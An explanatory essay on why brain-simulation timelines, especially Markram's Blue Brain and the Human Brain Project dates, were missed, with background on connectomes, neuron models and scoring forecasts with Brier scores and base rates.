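# Missed brain-simulation timelines and what they teach about forecasting AI milestones

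## What a brain simulation needs, and how a dated forecast is scored

Brain simulation is the attempt to reproduce the activity of a nervous system on a computer. It matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence because some researchers once saw it as a route to human-level AI that needed no theory of intelligence. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the idea that a computer could simulate the whole brain from a database of its parts and the local rules for how each part changes, without anyone knowing why the brain produces thought. They conceded that the work would require some understanding of how the brain functions, if only to decide which data to collect. They also thought the goal was well defined, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far away success was.

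Since 2005, large projects and small teams have publicly set dates for simulating worm, mouse, cat and human brains, and most of those dates have been missed. AI forecasters are still interested in the subject. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, discusses whether digital brains could arrive soon enough to reduce the risks of developing superintelligence.

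### Neurons, synapses and weights

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called an axon. Typically, the incoming signals add up as a voltage across the cell's membrane, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, or spike. But in the worm *C. elegans*, probably only a few neurons spike, and motor neurons seem to rely on smoothly graded signals, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

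Signals pass between neurons at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the first cell releases a transmitter that makes the second more likely (excitation) or less likely (inhibition) to fire. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current flows directly between the cells. The synaptic weight is how strongly one neuron affects another. Experience changes these weights and the neurons themselves, including their firing thresholds. Learning depends on these changes, which are called plasticity. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, a simulation built only on a fixed wiring map cannot learn, so it will not behave much like the animal for long.

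| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | |
| Fruit fly (adult brain) | about 140,000 | about 460 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 |

These counts are approximate. Some sources give the worm 300 neurons, and *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives the mouse 75 million. The human figure comes from four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a second laboratory's five female brains give 61 to 73 billion. The error hardly matters for judging forecasts, because each step up the table multiplies the count by several hundred or more.

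### Recordings, a wiring map and a model

An emulation needs recordings of activity, a map of the wiring, and a model that turns both into behaviour.

Researchers record neural activity either by inserting electrodes, which detect single spikes from hundreds to a few thousand cells, or by engineering animals whose neurons glow as calcium enters them during firing. The second method, calcium imaging, covers far more cells, up to about a million in mouse cortex, but often at only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate spikes in many types of neuron. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and the figure for the worm was roughly half.

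The wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which, usually down to the single synapse. Making one destroys the brain, because researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section in an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This correction, called proofreading, remains a major bottleneck for mammalian brains.

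The model is a large set of equations. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = V_{\text{rest}} - V_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t)$$

where $s_j(t)$ is the signal arriving from neuron $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the synaptic weight, and $\tau$ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to its resting value. When $V_i$ reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. This is a point-neuron model: the cell has no shape, only a sum. A detailed neuron model divides each cell into many electrical compartments that follow its real branches, each with its own voltage and its own equations for the channels that let ions through.

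Nobody has settled how much of that detail matters. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail between spiking point neurons and a model of the chemistry inside each compartment. Modellers can at least compare models that have the same number of neurons but very different amounts of detail. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* describes two models of the same 230,000-neuron patch of mouse visual cortex, one with about 50,000 detailed neurons at its core and one with only point neurons, and compares the firing rates of both with recordings from real mice.

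Computing power is a smaller obstacle than one might expect, at least for small animals. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has. But modellers lack the data to fill in the equations, above all the weights $w_{ij}$.

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, and modellers often use that number as a stand-in for the connection's weight. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, warn that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, point out that the same electron-microscope reconstruction can fit either an active synapse or a silent one. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one by one and measured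 how signals spread across 23,433 pairs, they found that the flow often differed from what the anatomy predicts, partly because some signalling bypasses synapses.

Recordings do not necessarily close the gap either, because many different settings of a model can reproduce the same activity. For example, if neurons A and B both feed neuron C and always fire together during a recording, weights of 3 and 1 predict the same behaviour in C as weights of 1 and 3. A longer recording of the same kind would not show which weights are right, but stimulating A alone would. For this reason, both Kording and colleagues and Zanichelli and colleagues call for experiments that perturb neurons while recording them, in addition to passive recordings.

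### Simulation and emulation

A simulation is a computer model that reproduces some features of a nervous system, with simplifications chosen by its makers. An emulation has to match a brain's parts and causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would, even in untested situations.

Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. They model a brain as a state $x(t)$ that changes by the rule $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$ for input $I$ and produces the output $g(x(t))$. A second system, with its own rule $F$, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, apart from a relabelling of states. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, so even an excellent copy would drift away from the original and fail the strict definition. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer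 standard, on which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because the diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

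By this standard, nobody has built a brain emulation. Schons lists the minimum ingredients as a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has them all. "Whole brain" is also a loose term, so Zanichelli and colleagues had to set their own threshold of at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

### A map, a size or a behaviour

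Announcements in this field tend to conflate three different achievements: finishing a brain map, running a model of a given size, and reproducing the animal's behavior.

The adult fly brain is the clearest case of a finished map. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a connectome with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Map milestones are comparatively easy to check, because outsiders can download the data, count the neurons and proofread a sample again. A forecast still has to define "finished", because the team estimates that the same brain contains around 130 million synapses. A forecast that required every synapse would have come out differently from one that required every neuron.

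Size milestones are even easier to check, but they are also much easier to misread. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons. *CerebroSim* (2026) lists it as having 47.8 trillion synapses and running on 14,012 graphics processors. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of real speed. But the team had no human connectome to work from. According to Schons, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. GeekWire quotes Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, who worked on a large mouse-cortex model. He cautions that running a model like this "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

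Most people think of behaviour when they hear that someone has simulated a brain, and it is the hardest of the three to define. The *Asterisk* essay proposes a sensible test for the worm. A simulated worm on simulated agar should move and react to a poke or a flash of light as a real one would, without its errors accumulating over time.

So far, models pass parts of such tests. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord into 172,433 point neurons, left the parameters untuned, and connected the network to a simulated body through two fixed rules. The simulated fly steered around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. When they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept the number and sign of its connections, it reached only 18%, which is good evidence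 that the behaviour depended on the real wiring. They also stimulated 15 pathways whose role in the living fly is known. Seven met the criterion for the animal's behaviour, four gave conditional or unreadable results, and four failed, so the model reproduces some of a fly's behaviour but is still far from simulating a whole fly.

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the success criteria for brain emulation in levels. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database combining the two, none of which they count as emulation. Next comes a model with basic brain-like activity, such as a sleep state, then one with the full range of a species' behaviour and learning, and then one that resembles a particular individual. A brain map therefore belongs to the lowest levels, and running a model of a given size is not one of the criteria.

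### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast that outsiders can check has an event, a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. Many famous claims about brain simulation include only an event and a date. For example, Henry Markram said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away.

The fly study tested a model rather than a forecast, but it shows how written criteria affect what counts as a success. Minnick and colleagues wrote down the measure and threshold for every pathway test before running it. In one follow-up test, stimulating a steering neuron had to lower the drive to the legs on its own side by 1.35 spikes per second. The result fell short by 0.004, so they reported a miss. Without a written threshold, almost anyone would have called that a success. Criteria can also be too lenient. Two steering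 pathways passed because they sent a stronger signal to the legs on the stimulated side. In the simulated body, that signal turns the fly away from the stimulated side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

Once a forecast has resolved, the Brier score measures how good it was. It is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

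$$B = (p - o)^2$$

A lower score is better. In an invented example, Ana gives an 80% chance that a laboratory will publish a complete mouse connectome by the end of 2035, and Ben gives 30%. If the date passes without one, Ana scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and Ben scores $0.3^2 = 0.09$. If a laboratory publishes one in time, Ana scores 0.04 and Ben scores 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. One score proves little because unlikely events sometimes happen, so forecasters average their scores over many questions.

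The score also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$. A project leader who believes 30% but announces 80% should expect a score of 0.46, instead of the 0.21 expected from announcing 30%. But funders don't have to look at Brier scores, and a bold date may have other benefits.

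An old claim that gives only a date has no probability to score, so its score depends on the probability a reader assigns to it. If "we will do it by 2020" is missed, it scores 1 if the reader treats it as a certainty and 0.25 if the reader treats 2020 as the speaker's even-odds date. Unless the forecaster gave probabilities for several dates, the score is also the same whether the event happens a month late or never.

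Forecasters can arrive at the probability in two broad ways. The inside view uses the details of the plan, such as the remaining steps, the speed of the microscopes and the budget. For example, an Allen Institute article of May 2026 reports estimates that scientists could fully emulate a zebrafish or fruit fly brain in three to eight years, and supports its optimism with recent advances in recording, mapping and modelling. The outside view sets those details aside and uses the outcomes of similar past plans. Those plans are the reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome is the base rate.

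Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten earlier projects promised a brain simulation by a certain year and two delivered on time. The base rate of 20% is a reasonable starting estimate for an eleventh project before anyone reads its plan, but with only ten cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Most of the argument, though, is about which projects to count. A class that includes the fly connectome and the Fudan run will have a much higher success rate than one restricted to models that had to behave like the animal. A forecaster who wants to know when a digital mouse will behave like a mouse should use the restricted class.

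## Blue Brain: a human brain within ten years

The best-known target date for simulating a human brain came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. In 2005 EPFL and IBM launched the Blue Brain Project, which he directed, to build mammalian brains in software from detailed neuron models. The launch announcement was cautious. According to SpaceDaily's *IBM And EPFL Join Forces To Uncover The Secrets Of Cognitive Intelligence* (2005), the partners gave themselves two years to model a circuit in the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, and hoped to model the entire brain "eventually".

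### The dates

Markram's timetable relied on the neocortical column, a cylinder of tissue about half a millimetre wide and 1.5 millimetres tall that holds around 10,000 neurons in a rat. He saw it as a module that evolution had copied, so a team that could build one column could build a neocortex by repeating it. The Kurzweil Library's *Mission to build a simulated brain begins* (2005), which summarises a New Scientist article from the week of the launch, gives "at least a decade" for this copying phase.

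Markram (2006) published a fuller set of dates in Nature Reviews Neuroscience that February. He wrote that a "highly accurate" column was possible within two years and a detailed model of the neocortex within five. A cellular model of the entire brain would "probably take the next decade". He didn't specify the species, but he expected detailed models of mammalian brains, including the human one, "in the near future". He also allowed that he might be off by "a decade or two". Two more decades would move the date for the whole-brain model from 2016 to 2036, so on the most generous reading the forecast hasn't failed yet.

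Three months later, during a visit in May 2006, he sounded much less sure. Boston University's *Mind over matter* quotes him as saying of the project, "It may not be completed in our lifetime".

By March 2008 Markram had dropped his earlier caution. "The column has been built and it runs," he told Lehrer (2008) in *Out of the Blue*, a profile for Seed magazine. "Now we just have to scale it up." Lehrer reported that a complete rat brain "should happen in the next two years", after which Markram would load it into a robotic rat. Markram also believed he could model a human brain on a single machine within ten years if computing speed and energy efficiency kept improving.

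Markram (2009) made the famous version of the prediction at the TEDGlobal conference in July 2009. At the end of his talk, *A brain in a supercomputer*, he told the audience that "it is not impossible to build a brain" and that "We can do it within 10 years". He said that if the project succeeded, it would send TED "a hologram to talk to you". Journalists usually write "a human brain", as in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours*, an article about his attack on IBM's claim to have simulated a cat brain. The transcript has only "a brain", but the press reading is fair because he had opened the talk by saying that his mission was to build a model of the human brain.

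| Stated | What would exist | Due | Kind of milestone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | "Highly accurate" rat column | 2008 | Size, plus undefined accuracy | Arguable |
| 2006 | Detailed neocortex | 2011 | Size | Missed |
| 2006 | Entire brain at the cellular level | 2016 | Size | Missed |
| 2008 | Complete rat brain, then a robot body | 2010 for the brain | Size, then behaviour | Missed |
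| 2008 | Human brain on one machine | 2018 | Size | Missed |
| 2009 | Human brain that can talk | 2019 | Behaviour | Missed |

Whether the column prediction came true is arguable. A 10,000-neuron version was running before the deadline, but Markram never wrote down what "highly accurate" meant. The robot rat prediction came closest to having a test. "If the robotic rat just bumps into walls, then we've got a problem," he told Lehrer. None of the dates came with a probability.

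Markram made a narrower promise while seeking European Union money for Blue Brain's larger successor, the Human Brain Project. RT Flash reported, in French, that he said his team would use the funding to provide infrastructure capable of simulating the human brain from 2023. A team could reach that computing capacity without simulating a brain.

His confidence came largely from his estimates of computing power. In the 2006 paper he estimated that simulating 100 billion human neurons in as much detail as the column would take about a million times more computing power. Better algorithms might cut the requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000, reprogrammable chips by up to another 100, and purpose-built chips by a further 10 to 100. Together, these could cut it by a factor of up to 10 million. He concluded that the simulation might be possible in principle with existing technology, though this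 would require most of the savings to reach the top of their ranges.

The target also moved. In the pitch for European money, Markram's human brain needed a computer capable of $10^{18}$ operations a second. In October 2015 he told a reporter that the project's rat-cortex simulation ran a billion calculations every 25 microseconds and that a human one would need a billion times more, according to Scientific American (2015). Taken literally, that is

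$$\frac{10^9 \times 10^9}{25 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{s}} = 4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{calculations per second},$$

or 40,000 times the earlier figure. The two numbers may not count the same kind of operation, but a gap that large suggests that nobody had a firm estimate of the computing a human brain would need.

### How Blue Brain built a piece of cortex

The method starts with thin slices of living cortex from two-week-old rats, whose neurons are easy to see under a microscope. In a patch-clamp recording, a researcher seals a fine glass pipette onto a neuron and measures its voltage. Markram had become known for patching several neurons at once, which let him stimulate one and measure the response in the others. Over about ten years, his laboratory recorded from thousands of neurons and sorted them by shape and firing pattern.

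The team then turned recorded cells into detailed neuron models. For each electrical compartment $k$ of a cell, a standard equation of this type gives the voltage $V_k$:

$$C_k\frac{dV_k}{dt} = \sum_c g_{c,k}\,(E_c - V_k) + \sum_l g_{kl}\,(V_l - V_k) + I_k(t)$$

Here $C_k$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge, $g_{c,k}$ is how easily current flows through ion channels of type $c$, and $E_c$ is the voltage at which that current stops. The second sum is the current from neighbouring compartments, and $I_k$ is the current from synapses. In 2008 each model neuron had about 400 compartments. Software adjusted the density of each channel type until the model cell fired like the recorded cells.

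This step was harder than the team expected. Published measurements of ion channels contradicted one another, and Markram told Lehrer that at first "the computer was just churning out crap". So the team built a robot to record day and night from hamster cells that they had engineered to carry one channel type each.

The software then generated many variants of each recorded shape and placed them layer by layer in a virtual block of cortex, following the measured numbers and proportions of each cell type.

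Nobody had mapped the wiring, so the software next searched for every point where an axon passed close enough to a dendrite to touch it. It kept only some of these touches as synapses, so that the model matched measured statistics such as the number of synapses per connection. The result is a plausible wiring diagram for rat cortex in general, not the connectome of any particular rat. In 2006 the search for touches needed much more computing than the simulation itself.

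Blue Brain also had to give each synapse a weight. The team used recordings of connected pairs of neurons to estimate, for each class of connection, the typical conductance, the probability of transmitter release, and how quickly the connection weakens or strengthens under repeated firing. It then gave each model synapse values from its class, with some random variation.

Finally, a supercomputer ran the network. The first machine had 8,192 processors, and the basic plan was to simulate one neuron on each, with messages between processors standing in for axons. The team compared the simulated activity with experiments on real tissue and revised the model where the two differed.

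### What arrived

The project's first full reconstruction appeared in October 2015 in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, by Markram, Muller and colleagues. It covers 0.29 cubic millimetres of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The block has about 31,000 neurons, classified into 55 types by shape, or 207 by shape and firing pattern. They form roughly 8 million connections with 37 million synapses. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*, a later study of the same model, gives the exact count as 31,346 neurons.

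The simulated tissue reproduced a range of experiments "without parameter tuning", as Markram and colleagues put it, and its activity switched sharply between neurons firing in unison and neurons firing independently. This is a real scientific result, and the block has three times as many neurons as the column Markram had planned. But it came seven years after the target date for a "highly accurate" column, and its makers called it a "first-draft" reconstruction.

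In 2019 the project released a much larger model, which described the wiring of the whole mouse neocortex and was intended as a basis for later simulations. Its wiring rules generate networks of about 10 million neurons and 88 billion synapses, according to the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*. In 2023 the project published a 14,000-neuron model of part of the mouse thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

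*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes Blue Brain's largest simulated model, which the project first released in 2023. The model covers eight regions of rat somatosensory cortex with 4.2 million detailed neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, about 140 times the size of the 2015 block. All of the neurons are copies or variants of 1,017 reconstructed ones, and they fall into 208 types, almost the same number as in 2015.

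The model leaves out most of the brain, so Isbister and colleagues replaced the input from the missing parts with noise, which they controlled with ten adjustable parameters. With one setting of those parameters, the model reproduced results from five published experiments on rodents. Two of the five had also been used to calibrate the model, so they are weaker evidence than the other three. Some of the data came from mice, adult rats or neighbouring brain regions, because nobody had measured the right tissue.

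The gap to a human brain, in neurons, is

$$\frac{86{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4{,}200{,}000} \approx 20{,}000$$

For the 2015 block it was 2.7 million. Even a mouse brain has about 17 times as many neurons as the largest model.

Between the 2015 paper and the 2023 release, the neuron count doubled about every 13 months. At that rate, it would reach the human brain's 86 billion around 2040. Starting instead from the 10,000-neuron column of early 2006 gives a doubling time of two years and a date in the early 2050s, so the choice of starting point alone moves the date by more than a decade. Both projections assume that someone pays for the computers and finds the human data, and neither shows whether the model would behave like a brain.

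On the tenth anniversary of the TED talk, Orbiter (2019) wrote that Markram "did not succeed." The following year, Mackenzie asked him in *The Markram Interviews Part Three* whether he had failed. Markram replied that his public dates were "vision statements". He said that the project's grants contained the actual scientific milestones and that independent scientists reviewed them regularly. He had also expected neuroscientists to share far more data than they did.

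Those are partial answers. Grant milestones are a better measure of whether the team did its job. But Markram himself gave the 2006 dates in a scientific journal, so the media didn't invent them. He also changed his account of the obstacle. In 2008 he told Lehrer, "What is holding us back now are the computers." Twelve years later he put missing data and standards first, though he still wanted a computer a thousand times more powerful for a human brain. He gave Mackenzie a new date of 2024 to 2028 for a first draft of the whole mouse brain, and said the human brain was not yet on the project's roadmap.

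Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, saying it had completed its mission to develop the main algorithms for building digital copies of a brain. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes the final product as a reference model of the mouse brain, detailed for most parts and simplified for lesser-known areas. The models capture average information about mouse neurons and are "not exact digital twins of a specific brain". An independent non-profit foundation took over in 2025 and offers researchers virtual laboratories where they can build and run models.

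Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists closing totals of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses "modeled". The neuron count matches a whole mouse brain, but the synapse count matches the 2019 wiring model of the neocortex alone, so the two probably don't describe a single network. Neither is the size of the largest published simulation.

### Did the detail matter?

Neuroscientists had doubted the plan from the start. Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, said it was "bound to fail" because the mind was still too mysterious to model. Waldrop reported in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* that one colleague said "It's crap" when Markram presented his plan to simulate a human brain at a meeting in Bern in January 2012.

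The more useful criticism was about how much detail a model needs. Nobody knew, and Markram had never specified what a finished column should be able to do. According to Popular Science's *This Simulated Rat Brain Is Amazing, But Won’t Solve Brain’s Mysteries*, many critics doubted that the model in the 2015 paper offered anything that simpler and much cheaper models could not. Bownds (2015), in *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation*, called the model a waste of money because its wiring was static, while real wiring changes. The project later did some work on this and in 2022 published a model of how synapses between certain cortical neurons change with activity.

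Markram thought the critics had the argument backwards. "I wanted to model the brain because we didn't understand it," he told Lehrer. In the 2006 paper he argued that there are always many ways to engineer a function, so a model that performs a task may work quite differently from the brain. A model built from measurements would let researchers change one ion channel or cell type at a time and see what it contributes. The Blue Brain Project's *FAQ* adds that experiments can never map every detail of a brain, so simulation has to help fill the gaps. This reasoning predates the missed deadlines, since the 2006 paper already gives assembling a century of scattered data as a reason to start.

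The project's own results support both sides. Isbister and colleagues rebuilt the wiring of their model using newer rules, based on electron microscopy of mouse cortex, about which cells inhibitory neurons target and where on the cell they attach. Inhibitory neurons then inhibited one another more strongly and needed more outside input to fire at realistic rates. The touch-based method had therefore left out a detail that mattered, and the detailed model was a good tool for discovering this. On the other hand, in 2020 Blue Brain and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem released Neuron_Reduce, a program that simplifies detailed neurons while preserving the relation between their inputs and outputs. Critics could fairly argue that if a simplified cell responds in nearly the same way, much of the detail is unnecessary, at least for that purpose. But researchers still need the detailed cell to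 check what the simplification loses.

I think integrating data is a reasonable aim for a research project, but it gives no basis for predicting when a simulated brain will work. If the model is being built to discover which details matter, nobody can know in advance how many details it will need or how long they will take to measure. *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* lists 14 achievements, including growing the branches of neurons mathematically and speeding up simulation software, but none of them requires a simulated brain to behave like the animal's.

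## The Human Brain Project: a European flagship, 2013 to 2023

The Human Brain Project (HBP) turned Markram's plan for a simulated human brain into a European programme with more than 100 partner institutions. It ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and ended without the cellular-level simulation he had promised within a decade. Even so, a panel of independent experts reviewed it very favourably in 2024. The project had stated several goals over the years, and the panel judged it by one that did not require simulating a whole brain.

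### The promise and the contract

The scientists behind the Human Brain Project submitted their proposal to the European Commission in October 2010. They wrote that the main goal was "to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain", but gave no date. Parts of the proposal were modest. They would have considered it a major breakthrough if a detailed model could do two things mice can do, steer around obstacles or remember where a reward was.

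Markram made bolder claims in public. In June 2012, when the HBP was one of six finalists for funding, he wrote in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* that the goal was a complete simulation of the human brain, and that the first simulations could be running "by the end of this decade", once computers reached $10^{18}$ operations a second (exascale). Around the launch, he said that the HBP would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the cellular level within ten years, according to Scientific American's August 2023 retrospective, *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

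Also in 2012, the consortium stated its goal much more carefully, as laying the "technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research that relies on information and communication technology. The project's closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, reprints the full statement, which mentions new understanding, treatments and computers, but no simulated brain.

Three years of preparation had also produced a ten-year roadmap. Daniel Pasini, a Commission officer who worked on the project, said in Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A* (2014) that under this plan the HBP would build six computing platforms "designed to allow" researchers to reconstruct and simulate a whole mouse brain by 2020 and a whole human brain by 2024.

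The first grant was narrower still. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research grants, it covered the first versions of the six platforms, a community of users, a theory institute and some pilot projects.

| Statement | What it committed the project to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, 2010 | "Pave the way" to simulating the complete human brain | None |
| Consortium's goal, 2012 | "Technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research | None |
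| Markram, around the launch | Cellular-level simulation of the human brain | Within ten years |
| First grant, 2013 | First versions of six platforms | 2016 |
| Pasini, January 2014 | Platforms that allow whole-brain simulation | 2020 (mouse), 2024 (human) |

Markram's claims implied a simulated human brain by about 2023, while the grant implied software and access to computers that other people might one day use to simulate a brain. Pasini's wording falls between the two. It includes dates, but a platform can be "designed to allow" a simulation even if nobody ever runs one.

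The project met the deadline in its contract. Pasini had said that researchers would be able to use the platforms within 30 months of the launch in October 2013, and a slide deck by the Human Brain Project (2018) gives their release date as March 2016, the 30th month.

Still, the simulation goal appeared in official project documents as well as in Markram's interviews. The grant record includes the aim of "ultimately" emulating the brain's computational capabilities. The framework agreement for the later phases went further. Its abstract, in Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *HBP FPA*, lists "high-fidelity reconstructions of the mouse and human brains" among the resources the core project would provide.

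### What the flagship competition rewarded

The competition that funded the HBP was partly industrial policy. In 2009 Commission officials feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing and digital services. They decided to fund a few "flagship" projects for ten years at about €1 billion each. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) reports that the official description called for a "visionary goal" and that the selection criteria included scientific vision, social impact and the size of the scientific community involved. Frégnac and Laurent were neuroscientists who had joined the project and become critics of it.

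A jury of 25 experts, including at least one neuroscientist, picked two winners from the six finalists. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision. The journalist Stefan Theil argued in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* that officials seemed to have examined the plan's feasibility less closely than its economic and political benefits.

Christoph Ebell, who was the HBP's executive director by 2015, told Theil how the claims grew. Someone in a meeting asks for a more exciting description, the applicants promise more, and soon everyone repeats the promise, "even the scientists". Ebell was repairing an organisation that others had built, so he had some reason to stress its early faults. But Frégnac and Laurent made a similar admission about themselves, saying they had joined despite disagreeing with some of the promises used to sell the project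 because they thought such an opportunity was unlikely to come again.

Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the HBP, doubts that it would have won funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". In *How Blue is the Sky?*, Frégnac (2021) likewise argued that the project's far-reaching claims were key to securing its funding, in what he called an "economy of promises".

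The other winner, the Graphene Flagship, is some evidence against this view. It set out to find commercial uses for an existing material, and it won the same prize without promising anything like a simulated brain. Since the jury worked in secret, outsiders can't tell whether the promise of a human brain won the HBP its place or merely did no harm. Either way, the applicants had little to lose by giving an early date, because the jury had to decide years before anyone could check it and nobody was going to score their forecasts afterwards.

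Even the €1 billion budget was partly a forecast. The plan split it equally between a core project, funded by the EU, and "partnering projects", whose scientists had to raise money from national agencies and other sources. Frégnac and Laurent called the second half "entirely hypothetical". The HBP eventually received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. If each half was meant to be €500 million, the EU paid about 81% of its half and other funders paid about 40% of theirs.

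Markram had warned in 2012 that he could reach the goal only with enough funding, so the €393 million shortfall partly excuses the miss, but it is probably not the main reason. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out in 2014 that nobody had a detailed connectome to guide the simulations, a common format for the data, or biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. The missing money would have helped with the data, but it could not have guaranteed the hypotheses.

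### The revolt and the change of course

The crisis began in April 2014, six months after the launch, when the HBP's leaders announced plans to sharply reduce experimental neuroscience in the larger second phase. They ended research on non-human primates and planned to dissolve the programme on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce abilities such as memory and perception. The programme's 18 lead scientists resigned. Markram later said there had been a dispute over how to divide the money.

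On 7 July more than 150 neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that many laboratories had refused to join at the start because the approach was too narrow and ran "a significant risk" of missing its goals. They called for a transparent review of the project's science and management, and said they would not apply for partnering projects if the Commission refused. This threatened the half of the budget that depended on outside scientists. The letter eventually gathered more than 800 signatures.

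Supporters replied that biologists had also attacked the Human Genome Project, which then succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent rejected the comparison, arguing that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technological problems, while the HBP had neither.

The HBP's board set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists, and all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. The mediators reported in March 2015 that Markram and two colleagues had controlled the board that distributed the money, and that several board members' own projects had benefited from its decisions. Markram also sat on every advisory board while reporting to them. The mediators wrote that the HBP had raised "unrealistic expectations" and lost scientific credibility as a result. Their first scientific recommendation was that the project define concrete long-term objectives it could achieve in the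 time it had.

According to Alexandre Pouget, a neuroscientist in Geneva, the mediators had also judged the simulation effort "non-credible". He told Science|Business (*€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract*, 2015) that he could not tell from the new agreement whether the HBP would rethink it. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* reported that the Commission's own review panel shared some of the protesters' concerns.

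The board had already voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee that Markram led, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). A 22-member board took over. The agreement the Commission signed that October restored cognitive neuroscience and required every research group to reapply for funding every two years.

Reviewers disagree about how much the science changed. Peter Dayan, one of the mediators, said a few days after the signing that only a "minor-to-modest fraction" of the scientific recommendations had led to meaningful change. The favourable review, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the consortium "responded in full". It also covered the eight years after Dayan spoke, which may explain part of the difference.

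The project's stated mission changed. Its leaders listed four aims in *HBP at the Halfway Point* (2018): to explore the brain's complexity at many levels, to turn the results into applications, to provide shared computing tools and data, and to build a community of researchers. A whole-brain simulation was no longer among them. In its last three years the project concentrated on merging its separate platforms into EBRAINS, an online service where researchers can find brain data, atlases and models and run simulations.

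### What the project delivered

The most complete product is probably the human brain atlas. Researchers cut donated brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and imaged the sections. They drew borders between brain areas where the arrangement of cells changed, and combined several brains to show how much each area varies from person to person. The atlas maps more than 200 areas and links them to data on fibres, receptors and gene activity, but it is not a connectome.

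EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions by September 2023, and Pipa and colleagues counted more than 1,000 datasets and 250 models on it. In March 2023 the Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but granted that amount the following January for work until 2026.

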